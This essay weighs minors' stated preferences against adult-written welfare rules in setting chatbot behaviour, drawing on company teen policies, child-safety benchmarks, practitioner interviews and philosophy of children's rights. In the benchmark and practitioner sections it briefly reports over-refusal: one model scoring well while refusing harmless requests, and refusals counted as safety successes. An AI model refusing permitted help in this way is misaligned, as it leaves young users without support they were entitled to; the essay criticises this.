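OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot built on these principles. Under the updated rules, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, the chatbot can steer them to a mode that works through it step by step. Parents who link their account to their teen's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. The announcement features several teenagers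 who have built things with ChatGPT, but it does not present them as advisers on the rules.

The homework rule matches what at least one child has asked for, since the boy who wanted a refresher on long division thought that getting the answer would be cheating. The rule about feelings conflicts with the preference of most adolescents surveyed by Kim and colleagues, who chose the chatbot that said it cared. Those who chose it were under more stress than the rest, so OpenAI may well be right to worry about dependence. But a target built from adolescents' preferences would push the model away from the adults' rule about feelings.

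Anthropic restricts its chatbot, Claude, to adults. As of March 2026, users reported their own age, according to the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for families. In some US states, Anthropic now also enforces the limit using ages supplied by app stores. Minors can still use its models through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets additional guidelines for products that serve minors, on measures such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring.

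*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of five chatbots, found that Meta's policy excluded children under 13 and Google's admitted them only with a parent's consent and a supervised account. Meta announced in October 2025 that its AI would follow a standard modelled on the PG-13 film rating when talking to teenagers. The raters who assign PG-13 to films are parents. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025 and estimates users' ages to enforce such limits.

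Readers can't tell from a company's minimum age whom it consulted, because 13 is COPPA's threshold and 18 is the usual age of majority, and a company can adopt either without asking anyone. A builder should ask for a record of the consultation before citing any company's teen rules as evidence of young people's views.

### Laws that favour written rules

Several laws push companies towards age limits and protective rules:

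- COPPA, already in force, gives companies a reason to keep out children under 13, because admitting them would mean obtaining a parent's consent.
- Some US states have passed laws that make app stores verify ages and share them with developers, and Anthropic is phasing in its use of this information state by state.
- California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take breaks and that they are talking to AI.
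- The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain harmful systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age since February 2025.

None of these laws requires a company to ask minors how they want a chatbot to behave. More rules may follow, since OpenAI has asked European policymakers to make under-18 safety policies and age checks mandatory. It has also released teen safety policies for other developers to use. If other developers adopt them, one company's rules, written by adults, could shape many products.

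### How a chatbot finds out that a user is a minor

A rule for teenagers works only if the system can identify which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may also use the general topics of conversations. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teen protections. Adults can have them removed by sending a selfie or identity document to an outside company.

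OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect, but its help page gives no error rates. To see why those rates matter, suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system correctly flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 accounts, one-third of the 135 flagged accounts would belong to adults, and 10 minors would still be using the adult version.

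These errors would also affect an opinion target built from feedback on teen accounts. In this example, adults would hold a third of the accounts supplying "teenage" feedback. That proportion would change as adults verified their ages and left, so the feedback could shift even if no teenager had changed their mind. A survey that confirms each respondent's age avoids this problem.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested whether chatbots could recognise children from conversation alone. The audit ran 1,050 automated chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. It used messages written for imaginary users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, as well as teenagers and adults. Some messages stated an age or school year, and others only hinted at it by mentioning schoolwork or television programmes. After each message, the audit asked the chatbot to guess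 the user's age.

| What the chatbot had to go on | Correctly placed the child under 13 |
|---|---|
| One message that stated or directly revealed the age | 93% |
| One message with only a hint | 19% |
| Six messages with hints, in one chat | 42% |

The last figure varies widely by age. After six hints, the chatbots recognised the 5-year-old in 10 of 15 chats but the 11-year-old in only 1 of 15. They identified teenagers correctly 78% of the time after a single hint. But those hints included an Advanced Placement exam and a school sports team, so a 15-year-old who just asks for a recipe could be much harder to recognise.

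None of the chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with an imaginary child, even after correctly guessing the child's age. In two chats, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult nearby or talking to one. The auditors call this "willful ignorance" and argue that a child who reveals their age in a chat gives the company "actual knowledge" under COPPA. Their argument is reasonable but not certain to succeed, since the guidance they quote says only that a stated age may count as actual knowledge in certain circumstances.

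The audit is also weak evidence about the teen protections that OpenAI uses now. The auditors were not logged in, so a system that relies on account history had no history to use, and ChatGPT for Teens did not yet exist. The audit does show that a model can guess a user's age without the product acting on that guess.

Telling a model the user's correct age can make a considerable difference to child safety. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes KORA, a fixed set of tests. The testers ran every model twice, once normally and once after telling it the user was a child of a certain age. Every model scored higher the second time, by 26 points on average.

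### Turning expert standards into scores

A developer also needs a way to check whether replies meet the standard. For *SproutBench*, Xing, Wei and colleagues (2025) used language models to write or adapt 1,283 test prompts for ages 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18. They gave the prompts to 47 models and scored the replies from 0 to 5 for qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age.

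The paper is inconsistent about who assigned these scores. In one place, the language model Qwen-2.5 scored the replies, and three child development psychologists rated a subset as a check. In another, child psychology experts did the scoring. Automatic scoring is more plausible, because 47 models answering 1,283 prompts would produce about 60,000 replies, each needing several scores.

Qwen's agreement with the psychologists was 0.78, measured by Cohen's kappa:

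κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of ratings that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.78 means the ratings agreed 89% of the time. This is good agreement between the model and the experts, but it doesn't measure how well the experts agreed with one another. If Xing and colleagues merged the psychologists' ratings before the comparison, the figure would hide any disagreement among them. The kappa also doesn't show that a child would find the replies helpful.

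Xing and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a risk. Their list of risk behaviours for adolescents includes "ideological challenges" and "value conflict testing", with 120 prompts between them. But a 16-year-old who argues with a chatbot about politics may be doing what adults hope teenagers will do. The highest overall score went to a version of Llama 2, an old Meta model that researchers have criticised for refusing harmless requests, so the scoring may reward caution too much.

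Yu and colleagues used more realistic material, the chat histories that their 15 young participants agreed to share. The three adults who labelled the exchanges were a specialist in youth digital safety, an AI specialist and an undergraduate with experience in AI ethics. They all labelled the same 15% of the exchanges, with an agreement of 0.84 on whether each was risky, and then divided up the rest. Most labels therefore reflect one adult's judgement, guided by shared definitions and regular discussions. The three adults marked 918 of the 3,999 exchanges as unsafe.

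While labelling, the team added seven types of risk to its original list of 84, including a chatbot "providing relationship advice". An adult could reasonably worry about a chatbot advising a 14-year-old on an abusive boyfriend, but a teenager who wanted help apologising to a girlfriend might find it absurd to call that a risk.

Yu and colleagues trained a program to detect risky exchanges using their labels and synthetic conversations. It achieved an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best existing system they tested. F1 is high when a detector finds most of the risky exchanges and raises few false alarms. The comparison defined risk by the team's own categories, which only their program had been trained on. The result shows that the program applies those categories well, but the comparison did not test whether the categories are right.

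KORA's safety scores are similarly hard to interpret. Herlin reports that models tended to score higher if they more often suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, and that how often they did so accounted for 77% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.77). Redirecting children to adults may keep them safe, but if the scoring guidelines reward redirection, the correlation would be high whether or not it helps any child.

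### What child-safety practitioners disagreed about

The August 2026 study *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* interviewed 19 US practitioners who work directly with young people in vulnerable situations, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. It used 12 scenarios based on documented harms to children, each with a message written in the voice of a young user, and collected real chatbot replies to the messages. Each practitioner saw two or three scenarios with two replies each, and judged whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same.

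In one scenario, a 14-year-old asks what to give a 33-year-old partner. A reply that only suggested gifts would pass many content filters, but the practitioners saw that it ignored the abuse. In another scenario, a young person mentions failing a test and asks where to find high bridges. These examples are the best argument for expert rules, because surveying other 14-year-olds about gifts or bridges would not reveal the danger.

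The practitioners also criticised refusals, which many safety benchmarks count as successes. One said that a child who finally seeks help and gets none may conclude that nobody can ever help. The practitioners generally wanted a chatbot to ask about the situation before giving advice, be open about its limits, and help the child reach a person who could offer support.

But they disagreed about how to do this:

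- One practitioner considered it potentially very dangerous to tell the child in a certain scenario to speak to their mother, while another approved of the same advice.
- Some wanted local clinics and support groups in the reply, while others worried about a chatbot asking children where they live.
- One wanted crisis conversations moved out of general chatbots entirely, while several thought that imperfect help was better than none.
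- One feared that mentioning school staff's duty to report abuse would scare children into silence, even though the information was correct, and it wasn't always clear whether practitioners wanted such information left out or just presented more gently.

The study can't show how common each opinion is, because the 19 participants each saw only two or three of the 12 scenarios, so each scenario had about three to five judges. All the practitioners worked in the United States, and they read single exchanges instead of long conversations. Because they work with children in serious difficulty, their advice is probably much more reliable on abuse than it would be on how a chatbot should talk to a cheerful 15-year-old about football.

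The disagreement about the mother also complicates KORA's finding on redirection. Sending a child to a parent is usually sensible, but it can make things worse if the parent is the source of the danger. A benchmark that gives a point for every mention of a parent would reward the response in both cases.

Averaging experts' ratings can hide disagreements among them. Suppose three experts rate one reply 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 2. Both average 4, but one expert thinks the second could do harm. Developers should publish individual ratings, or at least their spread, and have someone examine the reasons for any very low rating before using the average to train a model.

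### Whether the rules protect anyone

Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 empirical studies on youth AI safety published between 2019 and 2026, covering schools, homes and public services as well as chatbots. For most of the risks they found, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. Few had built any, and fewer had evaluated them. The evaluations often measured technical performance, such as a filter's accuracy, instead of whether children came to less harm.

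The review is limited because it drew 71 of its 100 studies from a single conference, and because companies may have tested safeguards without publishing the results. It is still a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof that children are safer.

The review also suggests that adults may overlook young people's loss of control when they define risk. Saha and colleagues organised the studies using six categories developed for young people and generative AI, among them mental wellbeing, toxicity and privacy. They had to add three more, including one for "control, agency, and power". Loss of control is easy to omit from a list of harms because a protective rule may itself cause it.

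### When to rely on adult rules

Rules written by adults work best when the possible harm is severe. A developer doesn't need a survey to decide that a chatbot should not give a suicidal teenager the address of a bridge, and waiting for one would be irresponsible. Writing the rules also requires no personal data from children, though enforcing them by age does. The rules can also protect children whom a survey would probably miss, such as those whose abusive parents would never let them take part. Practitioners meet some of these children at work.

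One objection is that cautious rules deny teenagers help they value. Supporters can reply that cautious rules don't have to require refusal. The practitioners opposed refusal, and OpenAI's principles call for safer alternatives and encouragement to seek support. This is a good reply as long as developers measure what happens after a child asks for help, rather than how often the model declines.

Minors could help test experts' predictions about how teenagers would respond to a model's replies. For example, one practitioner predicted that a girl who didn't see her relationship as abusive would not call a "national sexual assault" hotline. An anonymous survey could test different descriptions of the hotline without asking teenagers about their own experiences. The expert would still decide that the reply should offer help, and the survey would show which description makes teenagers more likely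 to accept it.

Another objection is that a label such as "safe for teens" presents adults' values as neutral facts. Defenders can fairly answer that every standard has authors and that adults also choose the questions in an opinion survey. Experts can at least give reasons that others can challenge, but those reasons are hard to challenge when a benchmark publishes only a score. A more honest label would be "rated by three adult psychologists using these criteria", with the criteria and the raters' disagreements attached.

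Developers can combine expert rules with minors' preferences by having experts remove dangerous replies and then asking minors to choose among the rest. For example, experts could reject any reply that encourages a crash diet, and teenagers could compare several safe explanations of healthy eating. This also protects the minors, because they never see the worst material. However, the developer can't learn from their choices whether the experts rejected too much. It should therefore also describe the rules to minors in plain words and ask which ones they would change, even if it decides that their welfare should prevail over their views.

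## Whether a child's views or a child's welfare should set the target

If adolescents prefer a chatbot that says it cares, but a safety rule forbids it to imply that it has feelings, the developer must decide whether the model should follow the preference or the rule. Philosophers and judges have long argued about when adults may overrule a child, mostly in cases about medical treatment, religion, schooling and divorce. Their arguments apply only partly to opinion targets, because they usually concern a decision about one child, whereas a target describes a whole group's answers.

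Developers can also record a view without acting on it. Concern for children's welfare can be a good reason not to do what most 15-year-olds want, but it is rarely a reason to leave their answers out of the data.

### The case for following minors' views

The argument for lowering the voting age can be adapted to opinion targets:

1. People affected by a decision should have a say in it unless there is a good reason to exclude them.
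2. A chatbot's behaviour affects minors.
3. The usual reason for excluding minors is that they aren't competent to judge.
4. Many minors are at least as competent as some of the adults who have a say.
5. So lack of competence can't justify excluding all minors.

Howard Cohen's 1980 argument for giving children the same rights as adults didn't need the fourth premise. Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* explains that Cohen accepted that children make worse choices than adults but thought this entitled them to advice rather than orders. Adults hire lawyers and financial advisers for decisions they can't make well alone, and children could have advisers too.

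The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives an objection to letting a child borrow an adviser's judgement. If she has to follow the advice, the adviser is deciding, and if she is free to ignore it, she needs the judgement she was supposed to borrow. This is a serious problem for a 4-year-old but less so for a 15-year-old, because recognising good advice is often easier than coming up with it. Many adults who couldn't draft a contract can tell when a lawyer is being evasive.

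Brighouse, in *How Should Children Be Heard?*, accepts that some 14-year-olds seem to judge politics better than many lifelong voters, but he defends a minimum age. The state can't assess everybody individually, so it needs a general rule, and a child who is ahead of her age only has to wait. He adds that parents are usually well placed to protect a young child's interests, while it is much harder to find anyone to do this for an adult with equally poor judgement.

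This is a good defence of a voting age but a weaker one of adult-only surveys. A researcher can ask each respondent a few comprehension questions and publish the results with and without those who fail, which no government could do with votes. Waiting until adulthood also helps less when a decision affects people only while they are young. By the time a 14-year-old turns 18, the developer will probably have replaced the model that helped with her homework. Parents may also protect a child's interests well without knowing her opinions, as the comparisons of parents' and children's answers showed.

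Opinion surveys don't require adults to be competent. An adult who has never used a chatbot counts as much in Pew's results as a daily user. A builder who excludes 16-year-olds for knowing too little, but keeps equally uninformed adults, applies a standard to only one group. Testing both groups or neither would be consistent. Testing both would change the reference population from "people in this country" to "informed people in this country", and might exclude people who understand the issue but read poorly. For most targets, it is better to test neither and report how much each group knows.

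Some reformers would give children votes through their parents. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents vote on their children's behalf. John Wall, in *Give Children the Vote* (2021), would let a parent or guardian use a child's vote until the child claims it. One objection is that parents would use the extra votes to support their own opinions. In a population of 20 children, 30 parents and 50 other adults, voting for their children would raise the parents' share of the votes from 37.5% (30 of 80) to 50% (50 of 100), even though no child had expressed a view. Filling the under-18 share of an opinion target with parents' own answers would have the same effect. Wall's version avoids this for any child who wants to vote, and a survey can do something similar by asking every child who is able to answer.

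### When judgement matures

How many minors satisfy the fourth premise is partly an empirical question. Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Cognitive capacity, which supports logical thinking, reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations, did not reach adult levels until after 18. They concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for decisions that mainly require reasoning than for those that mainly require restraint.

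The study compared different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up, so differences between generations may explain part of the pattern. It also reports averages, and some 13-year-olds reason better than some 30-year-olds. Reaching the adult average doesn't mean that a person has good judgment.

Good reasoning about medical decisions may come earlier. Weithorn and Campbell (1982) asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make hypothetical choices about treatment. The 14-year-olds generally understood the options and reasoned about them as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less, although they tended to make similar choices. The participants weren't ill or frightened, so the study measured calm reasoning rather than decisions in a real emergency.

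Austria lowered its voting age to 16 for national elections in 2007. Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger (2012), in *Voting at 16*, used a survey conducted around the 2009 European Parliament election to measure how closely people's political positions matched those of the party they chose. The match was about as close for 16- and 17-year-olds as for older voters. The younger group was less likely to plan to vote, but lower ability or motivation didn't explain this.

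By contrast, an earlier British study, Chan and Clayton (2006), found that 16- and 17-year-olds were less interested in politics and knew less about it than older people, and argued against lowering the voting age. But these teenagers couldn't vote, so they had less reason to learn about the parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a general version of this problem, in which denying young people a right stops them from gaining the experience that would qualify them for it.

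The Austrian study took each person's political positions as given, so it shows that 16-year-olds can choose a party that fits their opinions, but not that those opinions are sound. The ability to choose in line with one's opinions is more relevant to an opinion target, which depends on answers that express what respondents think.

The gap between reasoning and restraint also affects how a developer should collect minors' views. A 16-year-old filling in a questionnaire at school mostly uses abilities that have already matured, but if she talks to a chatbot at 2 a.m. after a break-up, she also needs self-restraint, which is still developing. Her survey answer about how a chatbot should respond to people in crisis may therefore be a better guide than what she asks for during a crisis. Developers who learn teenagers' preferences from thumbs-up clicks in live chats will mostly collect in-the-moment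 reactions.

### The case for following welfare

The claim that children have rights doesn't settle whether their views should prevail, because philosophers disagree about what a right is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two competing theories. On the will theory, rights protect choices, and children have no rights because they can't exercise choice. On the interest theory, children have rights because adults have duties to protect their important interests, and duties correspond to rights.

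The interest theory supports a welfare-first position because it gives a newborn a right to care without requiring her to have an opinion. Its weakness is that someone else has to decide what her interests are. A defender can reply that acting on one's own judgement is itself an interest. Brighouse, for instance, counts growing opportunities to make choices as one of the interests children have during childhood. On that version of the theory, adults who never let a 15-year-old decide anything are failing to protect her interests.

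The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, quotes his example of a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk. Cutting off her legs would violate, in advance, her right to walk down the street. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) notes that Feinberg compares adults to trustees, who protect children's rights partly against the children themselves. Millum reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

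1. Autonomy rights protect certain choices, so other people need a very strong justification to make those choices for someone.
2. Children who become autonomous adults will have these rights.
3. So other people will need a very strong justification to make those choices for them then.
4. So other people need a very strong justification to make those choices for them now.

Millum rejects the last step. If a man agrees today to lend you his pen, you may take it even if he would have refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, because respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now. A young child isn't autonomous yet, so there is no such decision to respect. Millum adds that the example of the baby is misleading because cutting off her legs would also violate her existing right not to be injured.

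A defender of Feinberg could reply that the owner of the pen can still say no tomorrow, but some things done to a child leave her with no choice later. This reply supports only a narrow rule against permanently closing off important choices, not a rule that parents must keep as many options open as possible. No parent could do that anyway, since time spent practising the violin can't be spent on football. In a separate article, *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights can support whatever is justified in claims about a right to an open future. Either way, a developer has good reason to treat irreversible harm differently from a bad choice that a teenager can correct next week.

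Schapiro defends adult authority without relying on the claim that children choose badly. In her view, that claim can't persuade anyone who thinks adults are entitled to make bad choices. She argues instead that children's choices aren't yet fully their own:

1. Overruling a choice wrongs a person as an equal only if the choice is truly hers.
2. A choice is truly hers only if she has a settled standpoint from which to accept or reject her impulses.
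3. Children are still developing that standpoint.
4. So adults can overrule children without wronging them in the way they would wrong another adult.

Schapiro compares childhood with severe depression. A severely depressed friend who suddenly wants to quit a job she loves may not be herself, and a child is *not yet* herself. Schapiro also sets conditions on adult authority. Adults must protect children's interests, help them become able to govern themselves and, as far as possible, give principled reasons for restrictions.

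In an earlier article, Schapiro described adolescents as typically "in search of themselves". PLATO's *What is a child*, from a US organisation for philosophy in schools, objects that this is also true of many adults, whom nobody proposes to treat like children. Schapiro can reply that she is justifying a general practice, not each decision made under it. That reply explains why societies draw a line between children and adults, but not why they should draw it at 18. Her argument is much more convincing for a 2-year-old choosing pyjamas than for a 17-year-old who has held the same opinion on immigration for years.

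Even if Schapiro is right, her argument doesn't justify leaving teenagers out of a survey. An opinion target records what people answer, and many adults also repeat what they heard from friends. Her argument limits how far teenagers' answers can bind the adults who decide what to do for them.

### Consulting children and balancing their interests

Brighouse takes a middle position. When someone buys a bottle of water, the shopkeeper has no authority to make her reconsider. Her view is authoritative, meaning that it settles what counts as her interest when others make decisions. A consultative view is one that others have to hear but may reject even when only the speaker's interests are at stake. Brighouse argues that children's views should be consultative:

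1. A person's view of her interests should be authoritative only if she is usually better placed than others to protect them.
2. Adults usually are, and children usually aren't.
3. Children know things about their own lives that adults need to find out.
4. So adults should consult children but make the final decision themselves.

Brighouse's main evidence on public policy comes from Wirral, in one of the most deprived parts of the United Kingdom. Children aged 7 to 14 ranked a list of measures by how much each would improve their lives. The measures had been suggested by children in an earlier survey. Safe, clean parks and action against bullies and vicious dogs ranked very high. "More teachers and smaller classes" came last, although Brighouse sees good reason to believe it would help them. Nothing on the list concerned housing, unemployment or poverty. He concludes that children understand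 their immediate needs well but not the wider causes of their problems.

The example supports consulting children about their daily lives. It is weaker evidence that adults know better, because Brighouse doesn't report how adults in the same area answered, and the children's parents might not have listed tax policy either. The children were also ranking other children's suggestions, so they couldn't choose a housing policy that wasn't on the list.

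Archard and Skivenes (2009), in *Balancing a Child's Best Interests and a Child's Views*, agree that children's views aren't authoritative but dispute that they have only consultative value. They hold that a child who can express a view has a fundamental right to express it, and therefore to take part in the procedures for deciding matters that affect her. The difference matters when adults think they already know what a child would say. Brighouse would prefer divorcing parents to work out their child's interests without asking her directly if asking would predictably hurt her, but even a good guess would not satisfy a right to participate.

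Brighouse's concern is reasonable when a 10-year-old would have to choose between her parents, but it is a weak objection to a short, anonymous survey about chatbots. On Archard and Skivenes's view, a developer would have a reason to ask teenagers even if it could accurately predict their answers from other data.

A duty to consult children can also have little effect on decisions. Skivenes and Magnussen, in *The Child’s Opinion and Position in Care Order Proceedings*, analysed 53 written rulings on care orders for children aged 5 to 11. In about seven out of ten cases, the child's opinion was missing or mentioned only very briefly. The decision-makers may have considered opinions they didn't write down, but readers of the rulings couldn't tell. Archard, in *Hearing the child’s voice*, asks what it means to weigh a child's view according to maturity. A developer can give a practical answer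 by publishing both the decision it would have made without the minors' answers and the one it made after reading them. If the two are always the same, outsiders have reason to doubt that the answers were given any weight.

The legal scholar John Eekelaar suggested in 1994 that a child's choices could help define her interests, an idea he called dynamic self-determinism. Nobody can know in advance which life will suit a child, and what suits people depends partly on what they choose. So adults serve a child's interests best by giving her a secure environment with varied influences, letting her developing preferences shape decisions, and revising those decisions as she changes.

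One objection to this approach is that a child's influences shape her preferences. A teenager who talks to one company's chatbot for hours a day may come to prefer whatever it offers. The requirement for varied influences partly answers this objection, but a chatbot's developer can't guarantee that variety. Another objection is that some decisions can't be revised. Eekelaar would not let a child's choice prevail if it endangered her physical or mental well-being, which answers this objection. The approach still suits products that change often, because a developer can survey a new group of 13-year-olds before each major model instead of relying on what teenagers wanted in 2025.

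In English law, a parent's right to decide about a child's medical treatment ends when the child can fully understand what is proposed. This test, now called Gillick competence, comes from a 1985 case in which Victoria Gillick, a mother, unsuccessfully challenged official guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to under-16s without a parent's consent. The reasoning is that parents have this authority to protect a child who can't yet decide, so it ends once she can.

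Later courts weakened the rule by overriding competent minors who refused life-saving treatment. A 15-year-old could therefore accept treatment her parents opposed but couldn't always refuse treatment her doctors thought essential. If a court can overrule a minor however well she understands her choice, it is deciding the case on her welfare rather than her competence. This is true even if refusing life-saving treatment requires more understanding than accepting it, as supporters of these rulings can argue.

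A chatbot can't reliably apply the Gillick test, since it may not know the user's age or how well she understands a decision. But the idea that competence depends on the decision is still useful. *Crianças e uma agência desenvolvida* similarly proposes basing rights on a person's agency in a particular task instead of on age, with matching responsibilities. In a survey, this means checking comprehension of each topic separately.

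### Whether "welfare" means adults' opinions

Critics of labels such as "safe for teens" suspect that claims about welfare just express adults' opinions. Someone has to weigh safety, learning, friendship, privacy and fun against one another, and adults usually do it. A company also has its own motive to be cautious, because a cautious rule may protect it from lawsuits whether or not it helps any teenager.

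The suspicion is fair for some rules, and Brighouse's distinction between two sorts of future interest helps identify which ones. Some interests are universal, such as good health, which nearly everyone will need whatever life they choose. Others depend on the kind of life a person comes to want. A rule against describing suicide methods protects a universal interest, while a rule against discussing religion or sex is likely to depend on how the adults who wrote it think people should live.

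*Deciding best interests* (Archard and Skivenes, 2010) recommends working out a child's best interests through reasoned deliberation and advises legislators against laws containing fixed assumptions about what is best for every child. Developers can't deliberate about each of millions of users, so they need general rules. They can still publish the evidence for each rule and review the rule when the evidence changes.

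A developer can test a rule by asking whether adults with opposing politics and religions would accept the evidence of harm behind it. If only adults who share the rule-writers' values find that evidence convincing, the developer should present the rule as those adults' opinion.

### Three questions about a chatbot

On a contested political issue, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, a target meant to represent everyone aged 13 and over should count the answers of 13- to 17-year-olds in proportion to their numbers. Welfare arguments offer little reason to exclude them, since recording their opinions on immigration doesn't harm them. The survey doesn't test adults on economics, which weakens the objection Brighouse might make that teenagers know too little about it. A 9-year-old who doesn't understand the question is different because she has no opinion to record.

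Feinberg's argument supports having the chatbot present a range of serious positions when it discusses immigration with a teenager, so that she can form her own view. A developer could therefore use the opinion shares to test how well a model represents the population and still have the model give users under 18 a balanced overview.

Minors have the best claim to decide tone and style, at least in replies meant for them. A 13-year-old is the best judge of whether an explanation is too long for her or a joke is embarrassing, and a developer can easily correct a bad choice. But some choices of tone may also affect a minor's welfare. A chatbot that says "I care" might comfort a lonely teenager or make her less likely to call a friend.

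Kim and colleagues' study can't show which effect is more common, because it didn't follow the adolescents over time. A temporary ban on AI models claiming to have feelings is reasonable while researchers find out. If a longer study found no increase in dependence or loneliness, the welfare reason for the ban would be much weaker, and the adolescents' preference should count for more.

When a child asks a chatbot for methods of self-harm, the child's welfare has to come before the child's views. The chatbot should refuse, as it should with an adult in crisis. Many of the most important limits on a chatbot therefore don't depend on a theory of childhood.

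Alerting a parent does need a separate rule for minors. A chatbot that told an adult's mother about his depression without asking him would violate his privacy. A similar alert about a 14-year-old might save her life, or it might put her in more danger if the mother is abusive. Teenagers' views are valuable evidence of the rule's likely effects. If many say they would stop confiding in a chatbot that alerts parents, they may have identified a problem that experts missed. Some would probably confide anyway, so the developer should also check what users do once the rule is in place.

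### A rule for sorting questions

These arguments support a wider version of the method in which experts remove dangerous replies and minors choose among the rest. Minors' views are the starting point because people affected by a decision are presumed to deserve a say in it. The case for preventing irreversible harm and the evidence that self-restraint matures late together justify limits on what those views can decide.

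1. List the possible answers or behaviours, including any that minors suggest.
2. Remove every option that is likely to cause serious or irreversible harm, based on evidence that adults with different values could accept. Ask minors how the options would work in practice before deciding.
3. Count what is left. If nothing was removed, views settle the question. If only one option remains, welfare has settled it. If several remain after some were removed, views choose among them, within welfare limits.
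4. Use the views of the whole reference population on public issues, and minors' own views on how the model should treat minors.

| Question | Options removed | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Should the country admit more immigrants? | None | Views of the whole population, including minors |
| How long should an explanation for a 13-year-old be? | None | Young teenagers' views |
| How warm should the chatbot sound to a teenager? | Claims to have feelings, for now | Teenagers' views within welfare limits |
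| Should the chatbot describe methods of self-harm? | Describing them | Welfare |
| How should it encourage a teenager in crisis to get help? | Keeping quiet about available help; ignoring a threat to life | Teenagers' views within welfare limits |

On questions of conduct, the developer needs a single policy rather than a copy of the distribution of answers. It can choose the permitted option with the most support, but it has to be careful when removing an option that many respondents chose.

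Suppose a survey asks teenagers what a chatbot should do when a user says she has hurt herself. 40% want it to keep chatting without mentioning help, 30% want it to alert a parent, 25% want it to keep talking while offering a helpline, and 5% want it to end the chat and show a helpline number. Experts then remove the most popular option. Among the remaining answers, alerting a parent leads with 50% (30 of 60). But suppose the 40% who lost their first choice would split, with 35 percentage points going to the helpline and 5 to ending the chat. The helpline would then have 60% and alerting a parent 30%. Dropping an option and rescaling the rest can thus select a policy when most respondents prefer another. The survey should ask for a second choice, or offer only the permitted options from the start.

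Each side would reject part of this procedure. Cohen would object to adults removing options, and would probably accept only limits that also apply to adults. He would want the chatbot to advise a 14-year-old in crisis to tell her parents, but would not want the chatbot to tell them itself. Someone who takes Gillick as the model would object mainly to applying the limits equally to all 14-year-olds, since some of them understand their situation very well.

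Brighouse would deny that minors' views alone can settle anything, even how long an explanation should be. If teenagers preferred short answers but learned more from long ones, he would expect adults to choose the long ones. His objection is strongest for a school tutor, whose purpose is to help pupils learn, and weaker for a general chatbot, because a teenager who finds the answers too long may stop reading.

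Archard and Skivenes could accept the overall structure but would want children to have a right to help set the limits, as well as provide information about how the options would work. Eekelaar would want the limits to loosen as a child grows, which a single rule for ages 13 to 17 doesn't allow.

Supporters of Feinberg's open future might find the second step too permissive, because it removes only serious or irreversible harms. A chatbot that writes all of a 14-year-old's essays for four years could leave her unable to write well enough for the career she wants, even if each essay does little damage on its own. Developers could judge the effects of repeated use as well as single replies. They would need evidence on how much pupils learn over several years, but many of today's teenagers will have left school before a four-year study of the latest models is finished.

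## Weighting and combining the answers: a worked example

Once a developer knows which questions opinion should settle, it has to turn the answers from minors and adults into a target. It can keep the two groups separate or pool them, and if it pools them, it has to decide how much weight to give each group. The weights can change the result as much as the answers do.

### The formula and its limit

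Pooling uses the same formula as the earlier calculation of what an adult-only target misses, except that the developer can choose the minors' weight, w, instead of using their share of the population:

P = (1 − w) · P_adults + w · P_minors

As before, the share of each answer moves by w times the gap between the groups on that answer, so for the total variation distance (TV)

TV(P, P_adults) = w · TV(P_minors, P_adults)

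Since TV can't exceed 1, adding minors never moves the target by more than w. If w is 0.07, the target moves by only 0.07 even when teenagers and adults have no answers in common.

The distance from the pooled target to the minors' answers is (1 − w) times the gap between adults' and minors' answers, where w is the minors' weight. Here w is 0.07, so 93% of the gap remains after pooling.

### One question, two groups

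Suppose the question is whether a chatbot should give a 15-year-old emotional support. This example uses parents as the adults because McClain and colleagues asked them a similar question. Of the 1,401 parents who had heard of chatbots, 19% were OK with their teen getting emotional support or advice from one, 60% were not, and 21% were unsure. The percentages given earlier are slightly lower because they include parents who had never heard of chatbots. The teenagers' figures are invented for this example.

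| Answer | Adults (Pew's parents) | Teenagers (invented) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK | 19% | 45% | 26 |
| Not OK | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| Unsure | 21% | 20% | 1 |

Half of 26 + 25 + 1 is 26 points, so the TV between the groups is 0.26.

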